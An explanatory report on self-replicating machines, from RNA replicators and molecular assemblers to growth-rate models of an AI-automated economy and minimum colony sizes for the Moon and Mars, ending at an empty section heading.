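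Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found an RNA, QT45, that is only 45 letters long and comes close to replicating itself. They started with trillions of random sequences and kept those that could join RNA pieces. Copying RNA takes two steps, because each strand is a template for its complement, like a photograph and its negative. QT45 can make its complement from three-letter pieces, and can make a copy of itself using the complement as a template.

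QT45 did these two jobs in separate reactions, each taking 72 days in ice at −7 °C and yielding about 0.2 per cent. The researchers supplied the templates and the three-letter pieces, which already carried the chemical energy needed to join them. For the second reaction they also had to add a six-letter piece, because finished copies tend to stick to the template and block further copying. QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days under its usual conditions, so about a third of it would break down in 72 days, much faster than it could replace itself.

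Copying is much faster with larger pieces. In 2009, Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce of the Scripps Research Institute reported a pair of RNA molecules that made each other from ready-made halves, doubling in about an hour. As with the robots that assembled modules, the supplied parts contained most of the complexity.

DNA can also serve as a building material. In 2017, a team at New York University reported copying pairs of small DNA rafts. Each pair attracted two loose rafts and held them side by side, ultraviolet light bonded them together, and heat released the new pair. After 24 cycles, the team had more than 7 million copies of each starting pair, which is growth of about 1.93-fold per cycle. Perfect doubling would have given nearly 17 million. People made all the rafts and controlled the heat and light.

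### The argument over molecular assemblers

Biological molecules need water, and they can't make most of the materials in a machine. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, which would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. An arm far smaller than a cell would pick up a molecular fragment, press it against a workpiece until a bond formed, then let go and fetch the next. Drexler imagined an assembler system of about a billion atoms. If it handled a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds.

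Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. Smalley first calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to place a mole of them, which for carbon is 12 grams. Assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves to be useful. Smalley then raised two objections:

- Fat fingers. A chemical reaction depends on the positions of perhaps a dozen nearby atoms. Controlling each one would take a separate arm, and the arms, which are also made of atoms, wouldn't fit.
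- Sticky fingers. Atoms would bond to the arm and wouldn't come off where the assembler needed them.

Drexler and colleagues replied that an assembler would position a whole molecule, whose own bonds would hold most of its atoms in place. They said they had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. Ribosomes already build precise products without such fingers.

In an exchange of letters published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, so they cannot make products like steel and crystalline silicon. Drexler replied that assemblers would work without water or enzymes, using machinery to bring the molecules together.

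Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since the ribosome is a clear counterexample to any general claim that molecular assembly is impossible. But the ribosome makes only one kind of chain, so it doesn't show that a dry machine could build a wide range of solids, including its own arms. In a 2006 review, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such systems, and recommended experiments.

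Experiments have since demonstrated parts of the idea. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, using only mechanical force. The result counts against the sticky-fingers objection, at least for one material, but the microscope was billions of times larger than the atoms it moved.

In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecular ring that slides along a strand and joins the strand's amino acids in order. Chemists had to attach the amino acids to the strand in the right order first, so each strand makes only one product. In 2017 the group reported a molecule that can make any of four versions of a product by using an arm to move its cargo between two reactive sites. Neither device can make any of its own parts, and chemists control both by changing the solution around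 them.

### Microbes as miners and manufacturers

A replicator could use living cells for some of its chemistry. A few grams of microbes would be enough to start with, because they copy themselves.

Companies on Earth already use bacteria to extract copper from ore. In 2019, a team led by Charles Cockell of the University of Edinburgh tested three species of microbe aboard the International Space Station on basalt, a volcanic rock common on the Moon and Mars. One species released more rare-earth elements from the rock than sterile liquid did, and weak gravity made no significant difference to the final yields. Rare earths could be used to make strong permanent magnets, but the microbes only dissolved them, so a machine would still have to separate them and turn them into metal.

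Microbes can't replace a lunar refinery. Copper-mining bacteria get their energy mostly from sulphide minerals, which are scarce in lunar rock. Cells also can't produce metallic aluminium, because the metal reacts with water to form an oxide or hydroxide. Microbes might supply acids for dissolving rock, but the replicator would still need electrolysis to remove the oxygen.

Microbes are better suited to making plastics. Some bacteria store carbon as a plastic that can make up most of their dry weight, and others ferment sugar into lactic acid, the starting material for the PLA that RepRap prints with. In 2025, a team led by Robin Wordsworth of Harvard University grew algae inside a PLA chamber, in carbon dioxide at about the pressure of the Martian atmosphere. The team suggested that algae could eventually supply the plastic for more chambers, but it hadn't done this.

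Microbes need shelter on either world:

| Need | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Ice in some dark polar craters | Ice in many places |
| Carbon | About 206 g per cubic metre of soil | Air that is about 95% carbon dioxide |
| Nitrogen | About 135 g per cubic metre of soil | Under 3% of a very thin atmosphere |
| Pressure | None, so exposed water boils or freezes | Under 1% of Earth's, so liquid water is rarely stable |
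| Warmth | Swings of more than 200 °C near the equator | About −60 °C on average |

Some microbes can survive these conditions while dormant. Clumps of the bacterium *Deinococcus* survived three years outside the space station, where dead outer cells shielded those beneath from ultraviolet light. But they didn't grow there, and the lowest temperature at which anyone has clearly seen bacteria multiply is about −15 °C.

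Growing the cells takes a lot of water. Yu and colleagues' culture reached 0.87 grams of dry cells per litre in 16 hours, so growing a kilogram at that density would take about 1,150 litres. The plant could reuse most of the water and grow denser cultures, but it would still need the first tankful. Ordinary lunar soil contains enough hydrogen to make only about 0.7 litres of water per cubic metre, so a lunar plant would need polar ice. The kilogram of cells would also contain about half a kilogram of carbon, as much as there is in 2.4 cubic metres of the soil.

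Mars is therefore a better place for biological manufacturing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Bremen grew a photosynthetic bacterium at a tenth of Earth's air pressure, in 96 per cent nitrogen and 4 per cent carbon dioxide, with imitation Martian soil as its source of minerals. The bacterium takes nitrogen directly from the gas, though a factory on Mars would first have to concentrate nitrogen from the Martian air.

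Microbes can also evolve to stop making the intended product. A mutant that stops making plastic often has more energy for growth, so its descendants can take over the tank. Operators on Earth then restart from frozen stock, and a replicator would have to do the same. It would also have to build the tanks, pumps and lamps for each new copy of the factory, because the microbes copy only themselves.

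## How fast copies could multiply

Some photosynthetic microbes double in under two hours, while the lunar factory NASA proposed in 1980 would have needed a year to copy itself. The time a system takes to double its productive capacity, called its doubling time, depends on how much it produces in a year relative to the equipment it needs. Von Neumann, who devised the universal constructor, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which a whole economy could grow.

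### The von Neumann growth rate

Start with an economy that has only one product, which serves as both material and machinery. To make one unit of the product each year, it:

- uses up a units of the product as inputs
- needs k units of it as capital, meaning machines and buildings
- loses a fraction d of that capital to wear each year.

After the economy has replaced its inputs and worn-out machines, it has 1 − a − dk units left. Every k units of new capital let it make one more unit a year. If it reinvests everything, its growth rate is:

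g = (1 − a − dk) / k

Suppose a is 0.5, k is 0.5 and d is 0.1. Then g is (1 − 0.5 − 0.05) / 0.5, or 0.9 a year. New machines start producing more machines straight away, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is therefore the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by g, or about nine months.

Halving k, the capital needed, would cut the doubling time to 4.4 months. If a + dk is more than 1, the economy uses more than it makes and shrinks, a failure that Ellery's "vertical closure" is meant to prevent.

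With many products, growth also depends on making them in the right proportions. Suppose an economy makes only metal and machines, and nothing wears out. Making one unit of metal a year takes one machine. Making one machine a year takes half a machine's worth of equipment and half a unit of metal. If the economy makes two machines for every unit of metal, it uses all its metal and grows at a rate of 1 per year, doubling in just over eight months. If it made more metal and fewer machines, it would have metal left over and grow more slowly.

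The general version replaces a, k and d with tables that have a row and a column for every sector:

x − Ax − Dx = gBx

Here x lists each sector's output. A gives the inputs each sector uses from every other, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital each sector needs. The left side is what remains of each product after inputs and replacements. The right side is what all the sectors together need to grow at rate g. In a connected economy, only one value of g gives every sector positive output. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy can sustain, and the solution also gives the mix of sectors that achieves it.

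### How fast an automated economy could grow

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder fills in these tables with 2017 American data for 398 sectors and uses government surveys to estimate how intensively each sector uses its equipment. The capital includes public roads, water systems and power utilities as well as private factories.

In the calculation, machines replace all workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it runs day and night. Each worker's replacement also needs computing. A server and its share of a data centre cost $425,000 and do the thinking of about 130 people. The economy also has to make the robots and servers.

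The table shows the results if plants run around the clock except during maintenance. Each row includes the effects of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
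| Some consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots and computing have little effect because they are only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the second row would fall to 0.46, which still means doubling in 18 months. The result also holds outside the United States. With coarser data and free labour, the series gives rates of 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France.

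#### Delays and consumption

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because a machine that waits to start work misses more growth. If new capital takes L years to become useful, the one-product formula becomes:

g × e^(gL) = (1 − a − dk) / k

In the earlier example, a six-month delay lowers g from 0.9 to 0.65 and lengthens the doubling time from nine months to 13.

The table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders don't need all the materials on the first day. Six months is therefore realistic for a factory that takes a year to build.

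Consumption slows growth because whatever people consume can't become new machinery. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Consumption would double at the same rate, so people could become richer quickly without reinvesting everything.

#### Replacing fossil fuels

The third row of the table doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling. The doubling is meant to cover both poorer deposits and the switch away from fossil fuels, but it probably understates the cost of the switch. A separate calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces fossil fuels completely, using projected costs for 2030. Growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, which is too little to last through the night.

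Adding the table's delays would lower the solar figure to roughly 0.4, a doubling time of about 21 months if nothing is consumed. Binder also says that at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

#### Getting to the fastest mix

Today's economy is far from the mix that grows fastest:

| Sector | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
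|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

Binder therefore modelled the transition separately, dividing the economy into 71 sectors. Investors would compete for the few machine tools available, and prices of physical goods would rise at first. Machinery output could double within months because so little of today's economy makes machinery. Electricity output would take about four years to double, then another two to double again, because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

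So even if AI could do every job tomorrow, annual doubling would be several years away. A replicator shipped to the Moon could skip this transition, because its designers could choose the best mix of machines for the seed.

#### Better methods

The main results assume that factories keep using the methods of 2017, which suit human workers. Factories without people wouldn't need offices, and their vehicles wouldn't need cabs. Binder estimates that the growth rate could rise to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, using only methods that industry has already tried.

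It would also make sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger by the time a machine built to last 30 years wore out, and the machine's output would hardly matter.

Older production methods can also allow faster growth. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per unit of output than it does today, and if labour were free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as today's. Some replicator designers already favour 18th- and 19th-century processes because the machines are easier to copy. If those machines also need less capital per unit of output, they could copy themselves faster.

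#### Why energy is the tightest limit

A sector's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce as much of the sector's product as building that equipment requires, including what suppliers use. For power stations, it is the time they take to generate the electricity that went into building them. An economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any of its sectors. In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, Binder finds these payback times:

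| Sector | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days |

Electricity alone therefore limits growth to 0.64 a year, even if everything else were free.

Binder also sketched a solar power system designed to copy itself as fast as possible. The panels are thin plastic sheets that robots roll out on the ground, and each component needs to last only a year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Binder calculates that it would need at least 16 days to double, counting the factories that make the equipment and the time it takes to build them.

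This limit applies only to energy production, so robots, vehicles and chips could still slow the economy down. The design also depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year. The current design wouldn't work on the Moon, because its batteries need oxygen from the air and the lunar night lasts two weeks.

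### How doublings might shrink to days

In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar starting point by simpler methods, then consider in three stages how much growth could speed up.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Better instructions might double each worker's output, better organisation might triple each firm's, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold, which Forethought thinks could happen within a few years.

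In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways:

1. Compare output with capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running day and night under AI management could reduce this to a year or less.
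2. Ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. New factories are expensive to build quickly, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers bring it back to about a year.

They give more weight to the first method, which is a rough version of Binder's calculation. Binder and a colleague suggested it to them, so its agreement with Binder's calculation isn't independent confirmation.

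The third stage is nanotechnology, which Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls "atomically precise manufacturing". Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. In most industries they looked at, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. They estimate one to five doublings for robots, and assume that halving the cost also halves the doubling time.

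They then estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and each needed 100 watts like a human body, there could be 100 trillion. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so the number could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Doubling time after 30 doublings | Total time taken |
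|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years |

The last row is impossible, so the trend can't continue that far. Cheaper robots also aren't necessarily faster to build, because they may still have to wait for a factory, and their paint still needs time to dry.

Davidson and Hadshar therefore use animals to estimate a limit on how fast machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains, so complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and no known organism starts from rock, makes a wide range of machines and doubles in days. Forethought calls the note rough and warns that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

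### Do smaller replicators copy themselves faster?

The idea that nanotechnology would be quick relies partly on size. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones, and Freitas and Merkle fitted a trend to data on 126 species and nine artificial systems:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A replicator that weighs 10,000 times as much should take ten times as long. The trend gives 53 minutes for a typical bacterium, seven months for a one-kilogram replicator, and ten years for NASA's 100-tonne factory.

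One theory derives the fourth root from the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply an organism's tissues. Machines don't need such networks, and for them Freitas and Merkle expect the time to grow with the cube root of mass, or in proportion to length. A robot arm half as long can move its tip at the same speed but has half as far to go. The Autofac, the proposed machine shop in a one-metre box, relies on this effect. Under either rule, a 10-tonne factory would take roughly half as long to copy itself as a 100-tonne one.

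According to Freitas and Merkle, the biological data combine gestation times for mammals and birds, times to first flowering for trees, and times between divisions for bacteria. Gestation times make large animals look faster at copying themselves than they are, because a newborn elephant is far from being an adult. Individual species can also be far from the trend. For a *Prochlorococcus* cell, which weighs about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, the trend predicts a copy every half hour, but the cell takes about a day.

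The evidence from machines is weaker still. Freitas and Merkle discuss six of the artificial systems. Four are unbuilt designs: Freitas's interstellar probe, NASA's lunar factory, a molecular assembler and the "auxons", which are solar-powered desert robots. Of the two that exist, one is a type of industrial 3D printer that doesn't make complete copies of itself. The other is a LEGO robot from Johns Hopkins that assembled copies from ready-made modules much faster than the trend predicts.

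| System | Mass | Replication time | Time on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probe (design) | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |
| Lunar factory (design) | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3D printers (real, but can't fully copy themselves) | 200–500 kg | 1–3 months | 2–3 years |
| Auxons (design) | 20 kg | 5 months | 14 months |

Freitas and Merkle describe the probe, the factory and the auxons as close to the trend. A tenfold difference in replication time looks small on a chart that spans nearly 20 powers of ten in mass, even though it is the difference between one year and ten. The replication times are also the designers' own guesses.

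The trend also can't apply to whole economies. Under it, a billion tonnes of machinery would take more than 500 years to double, but Binder's much larger economy doubles in about one year. Thousands of factories in an economy expand at once, and each new one adds to output as soon as it opens, without waiting for a second complete economy to be built. A large lunar industry could grow in the same way, so shrinking its machines isn't the only way to speed up its growth.

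Freitas and Merkle also argue that only microscopic replicators, which might copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, would be worth building commercially. A millionfold expansion takes about 20 doublings, which they estimate would take ordinary machinery two to 20 years. An investor would have to pay skilled operators throughout that time and would end up with an outdated factory. This argument is less convincing if AI can replace the operators, or if the factory can sell part of its output while it grows.

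### Arguments for slower growth

Many economists expect AI to add no more than a few percentage points to growth. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, these forecasts amount to a prediction that AI won't automate everything. That is mostly right, since the tables leave room for rapid growth if machines can do all the work, but the calculation gives no reason to think they will. Grilo (2026) similarly argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

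#### Chips

A commenter on Binder's series suspected that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be the main obstacle, because chip making is complicated and has long lead times. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also says that chip production probably has the longest delays of the processes through which AI could improve itself.

Binder, replying on the forum as djbinder, argued that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to slow growth much, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. A rough calculation supports this. If chips and chip plants make up 6 per cent of all capital and take two years longer to deliver than everything else, an economy that would otherwise grow at 0.79 a year would grow at about 0.68, and its doubling time would rise from 11 months to 12.

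However, this applies only to an economy that has already built enough chip plants. During the transition, money might not speed up the few firms that know how to make the most precise equipment. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, although American chip makers buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. djbinder accepted that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector and said the question needed more work. For now, chips look more likely to delay the start of rapid growth than to prevent it, especially if robots can use older chips.

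#### Raw materials

Metals would run short slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more capital it would take to mine each tonne if the economy were ten times its present size:

| Metal | Capital needed per tonne, compared with now |
|---|---|
| Iron | 1.4 times |
| Aluminium | 1.4 times |
| Copper | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 4 times |

The growth economy uses mostly steel, and aluminium can replace copper in many wires and motors. Over the first several doublings, costlier metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

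Oil is a greater problem, because people have already extracted about half of the recoverable supply. The rest could support about one doubling of the world's capital, but not a fivefold increase. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate, so the economy would have to switch to other energy sources.

These estimates stop at a tenfold expansion, which would take less than four years at one doubling a year. Ten doublings would make the economy a thousand times larger, and 2017 methods would be a poor guide to what it could mine by then.

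#### Demand

Binder argues that people would want many more goods than are made today, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would depend more on what owners and governments wanted, and they might keep expanding to compete with one another. If two countries with equal industry could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the industry of the second after two years.

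Competition gives countries a reason to grow, but they could still agree to limits or regulate. Binder accepts that regulation would slow this growth but doubts that every country would hold back for long. That doubt is a political judgement, which the input-output tables can't support or refute.

#### Jobs that machines can't do

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people would move into that task from all the others. This assumes that they could learn the work and would be in the right place. On Earth, that might be true enough for production to double about four times. A lunar factory with no crew would have no workers to move.

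### Why the growth rate doesn't reveal the smallest size

The von Neumann equation leaves out the minimum size of real plants, so a growth rate of 0.8 a year for the American economy doesn't mean that a small part of it could grow at that rate, or at all. If every sector's output were a million times smaller, the growth rate g would stay the same. The capital in Binder's tables is worth about $34 trillion, so the equation gives the same growth rate for an economy with $34 million of capital. But that economy would have only a millionth of each chip factory, which couldn't make any chips.

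The idle machines in a compact replicator would also raise k, the capital needed for each unit of output. In the one-product example, doubling k to 1 would lower the growth rate from 0.9 to 0.4 and lengthen the doubling time from 9 to 21 months. National accounts record only what whole industries buy, so they can't show how few machines a compact replicator would need.

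## Whether human colonies may come first

National economies already reproduce themselves, because people do whatever the machines can't. A settlement in space could work in the same way, so it might learn to live without Earth before anyone builds a replicator. It helps to separate three milestones:

- An outpost has people living in it but depends on shipments from Earth. The International Space Station has been one since 2000.
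- A self-sufficient colony would survive and keep its industry going if the shipments stopped.
- An unattended replicator copies itself with nobody on site and nobody steering it from Earth.

Space agencies already plan outposts on the Moon, so one will probably be built before either a self-sufficient colony or an unattended replicator. It is much less clear which of those two would come next.

### The argument for colonies first

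The argument has no standard source, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People already reproduce, learn new trades and improvise repairs.
2. A colony can therefore run on industry that is only partly automated.
3. An unattended replicator needs a machine for every task, including the repairs that robots find hardest.
4. The colony is therefore the easier goal.

Several sources each support part of the case that human colonies may come first. Binder points out that nobody can manufacture workers, which suggests that a settlement with people in it has a head start. The series *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats repair as particularly hard to automate. Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements* suggests that factories that rely partly on people may be a near-term solution until machines can run alone.

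Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, comes closest to concluding that human colonies may come first. In an interview about settling space with Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Zubrin tended to imagine people travelling long distances in spaceships. He mentioned self-replicating robots that prepare the way as another possibility. He predicted that people will go, but he didn't argue that a colony is easier to build than a self-replicating machine.

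The case for colonies coming first is strongest on control and repair. People do the work of the computers, cameras and dexterous hands that a replicator would struggle to make, and a colony can raise new people without a chip factory. People also cope with unexpected problems. In 1973, the first crew of Skylab, an American space station damaged during launch, saved it by putting up a makeshift sunshade and cutting free a jammed solar panel.

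However, people multiply slowly. If women have three children each on average and a generation takes 30 years, a population doubles in about 51 years. A colony of 1,000 would take about 390 years to reach 200,000. A large colony would have to grow mainly by immigration, so the cost of moving people is very important.

### What a colony needs that a replicator doesn't

People would reduce a colony's need for automation, but the colony would still need nearly the same mines, refineries and workshops as a replicator, plus more industry to keep its people alive.

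| Need | Unattended replicator | Self-sufficient colony |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, glass, parts and power | For its own machines | For machines, homes and greenhouses |
| Control and repair | Computers, sensors and robots | People, with whatever machines they have |
| Air, water and food | None | Every day |
| Medicine | None | Drugs, instruments and trained staff |
| New workers | As fast as the factory can build them | About 20 years each |

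A colony also has less time than a factory to fix its mistakes. A factory can stand idle for months while robots work out a repair, but a colony has to restore a failed air supply before its people suffocate.

#### Air, water and food

The International Space Station recovers about 98 per cent of its water and roughly half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide that its crew breathes out. Nearly all of its food comes from Earth. With the station's recycling, a person who uses 3.8 litres of water, 0.84 kilograms of oxygen and 1.8 kilograms of packaged food a day would need about 840 kilograms of supplies a year, including 660 kilograms of food. A settlement of 110 people would need 92 tonnes a year.

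A colony on Mars wouldn't have to recycle water and oxygen perfectly, because it could get more from the ice and air, but it would have to grow its food. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) cites a simulation in which 500 people on a mixed diet needed 0.45 square kilometres of farmland, or 900 square metres each. At that rate, 110 people would need about 10 hectares. If the greenhouses held air at a third of Earth's pressure, the air would push outwards on every square metre of their walls and roofs with a force equal to the weight of about 3.5 tonnes on Earth.

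People have lived in sealed habitats on Earth that recycle much more than the space station does. In the early 1970s, crews spent six months in BIOS-3, a steel building in Siberia where plants renewed the air and provided some of the food. In 2017 and 2018, volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing for a total of 370 days, and the team reported recycling about 98 per cent of the materials.

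Eight people moved into Biosphere 2 in Arizona for two years in 1991, and the oxygen in the air unexpectedly fell from 21 per cent to about 14.5 per cent before the operators pumped in more. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide they produced, so the plants couldn't turn it back into oxygen.

All three habitats used electricity, equipment and spare parts from outside. They are good evidence that a small group can recycle most of its air and water, but they didn't test whether the group could make a new pump.

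#### Medicine and childbirth

Nobody has conceived or given birth to a child in space. Beckstead's 2014 review for the Global Priorities Project reports that experiments with mouse breeding and fish eggs in space had gone badly, probably because of weightlessness. But medaka fish mated in orbit in 1994, and some of their eggs hatched there.

Nobody knows whether children would grow up healthy on the Moon, which has a sixth of Earth's gravity, or on Mars, which has 38 per cent. A rotating space station could imitate Earth's gravity. *Mars Colonization* argues that a settlement's survival would depend on early settlers having enough healthy children, with immigration becoming a secondary source of people. Good industry wouldn't save a colony if pregnancy failed in low gravity, a problem replicators don't have.

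A colony would also need medicines. It could bring a supply, but many expire within a few years, and making even a small number of them would require a chemical industry that a replicator does not need.

### How many people a colony needs

Estimates run from 22 people to a billion, mainly because they answer different questions.

#### Enough people to keep an outpost going

*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) produced the figure of 22. The team simulated settlements for 28 years and counted one as stable if it kept at least 10 people. They based this minimum on two skills for each of five kinds of work (air, water, food, waste and disasters). Every settlement that started with more than 50 people stayed above the minimum, so the team tested smaller ones.

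Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars* reports that the simulated settlers received regular supplies from Earth. The figure of 22 therefore applies to an outpost dependent on Earth. Jean-Marc Salotti, an astronautics researcher in Bordeaux, told Live Science that 22 people couldn't sustain an autonomous colony.

#### Enough people to do the work

Salotti's own estimate is 110, and it comes from comparing the hours of work that survival on Mars requires with the hours that people have. The colony can survive if:

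Σ rᵢ / n^(αᵢ) ≤ c

Here n is the number of settlers and c is the working time each has in a year. For each activity i, rᵢ is the time that one person living alone would spend on it, and αᵢ measures how much time sharing the work saves. For making oxygen, α is 0.7, so with 110 people each person spends about a twenty-seventh of the time they would need alone. For building homes, α is 0.3, and each person still spends about a quarter of that time. With fewer than 110 people, there isn't enough time for all the activities.

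The calculation seems to contain a slip. Salotti allows 10 hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, which should leave 14 for other things, but then counts only 10 as working time. Correcting this would lower the minimum.

The assumptions about industry matter more. Half of the settlers' working time goes to children, health care, culture and other social activities. The other half, about 150,000 hours a year, equals 75 full-time jobs on Earth and would have to cover growing food, running the air and water systems, mining ore, and making metal, glass, solar cells and spacesuits. Salotti assumes the settlers could do this without computers or robots, although he expects solar cells and spacesuits to be difficult and a modern society to take centuries to build.

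#### Enough people to avoid inbreeding

*World ships*, by Hein and colleagues, compares estimates of how many people a starship would need if its crew were isolated for centuries. The anthropologist John Moore thought 80 to 150 would be enough, because bands of hunter-gatherers have survived at low densities for thousands of years. But those bands also found partners in neighbouring groups. Cameron Smith, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier recommended 14,000 to 44,000, so that about 10,000 would be left after a disaster.

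Frédéric Marin developed a program that simulates each crew member's life. In an early version, a crew of 150 became inbred and shrank to a third of its size in 200 years. In a later version, the crew could adjust its rules on who could have children and when, and a crew of 98 could last for more than 6,000 years. That version left out mutation and genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants, so Marin's team called 98 a lower limit.

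Population geneticists measure this risk by the rise in inbreeding per generation, which is 1/(2N), where N is the effective population. This is usually smaller than the number of people because not everyone has the same number of children. If N is 50, inbreeding rises by 1 per cent per generation and reaches about 10 per cent after ten generations, compared with 6 per cent for a child of first cousins. If N is 500, it reaches only about 1 per cent after ten generations.

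Beckstead's review notes that a colony could cheaply increase its genetic diversity by bringing frozen sperm or embryos. Genetics is therefore unlikely to determine how large a colony has to be.

Hein and colleagues now suggest villages of about 1,000 people, several of which could travel together. Early farming villages averaged 1,088 people and mostly supported themselves, but they are a weak guide to life on Mars because their residents didn't have to produce air or wear spacesuits.

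#### Enough people to run a modern industry

The science-fiction author Charles Stross gives much larger numbers. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes his estimate that maintaining today's technology would take between 100 million and a billion people. Civil aviation alone might need half a million. Even a speciality with only 500 experts would have to train about 20 new ones a year, along with their future teachers.

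Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* reaches about 600 million using a different calculation. It starts with an American population of 400 million, then adds 100 million people elsewhere who make goods and services for the United States and 100 million more who supply those people.

These figures are for all of today's technology, but a colony could do without airlines and most consumer products. Stross told Beckstead that a colony able to replace industrial civilisation would still need at least hundreds of thousands of people. This is an informed guess that isn't based on a list of jobs. *Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey's minimum of 5,000, which lies between Salotti's figure and Stross's.

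| People | Estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Mars model of 2023 | Most industry, because supplies come from Earth |
| 98 | Marin's program | The work that people have to do |
| 110 | Salotti | Computers, robots and most modern industry |
| 14,000–44,000 | Smith | The work that people have to do |
| Hundreds of thousands | Stross, for a colony | A count of the jobs |
| 100 million–1 billion | Stross, for today's technology | Ways to simplify that technology |

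The number of people a colony needs therefore depends mostly on how much they make and how much of the work machines do. Better machines would let a smaller colony survive, but they would also bring an unattended replicator closer. This weakens the argument that colonies will come first, because a small colony with modern industry would need much of the automation it was supposed to do without.

### The argument for machines first

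Stross doubts that people will settle space without radical advances in AI or in copying minds onto computers. In the interview with Beckstead, Stross said colonisation by flesh-and-blood people looked "extremely challenging", while colonisation by advanced AI or copied minds looked feasible. But Stross wasn't sure that such AI is possible in principle.

Beckstead interviewed four people for the review, which is about reaching other stars but also covers what an independent civilisation would require. Beckstead thought the most uncertain step was building that civilisation on arrival. Beckstead's intuition was that machines able to do essentially all human tasks could build it, even in a very hostile place.

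The review took 36 hours, and Beckstead accepted that this part would need much more work to persuade a sceptic. AI has improved enormously since 2014, which makes the intuition more convincing for planning and design, but less so for repair, where robots still lag.

In *A conversation with Geoffrey Landis on space colonization on 10 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Landis, a NASA scientist, pointed out that nobody has shown that people can live in a space colony, or that machines can keep working for the hundreds or thousands of years that a voyage to another star might take.

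#### A habitat that robots build

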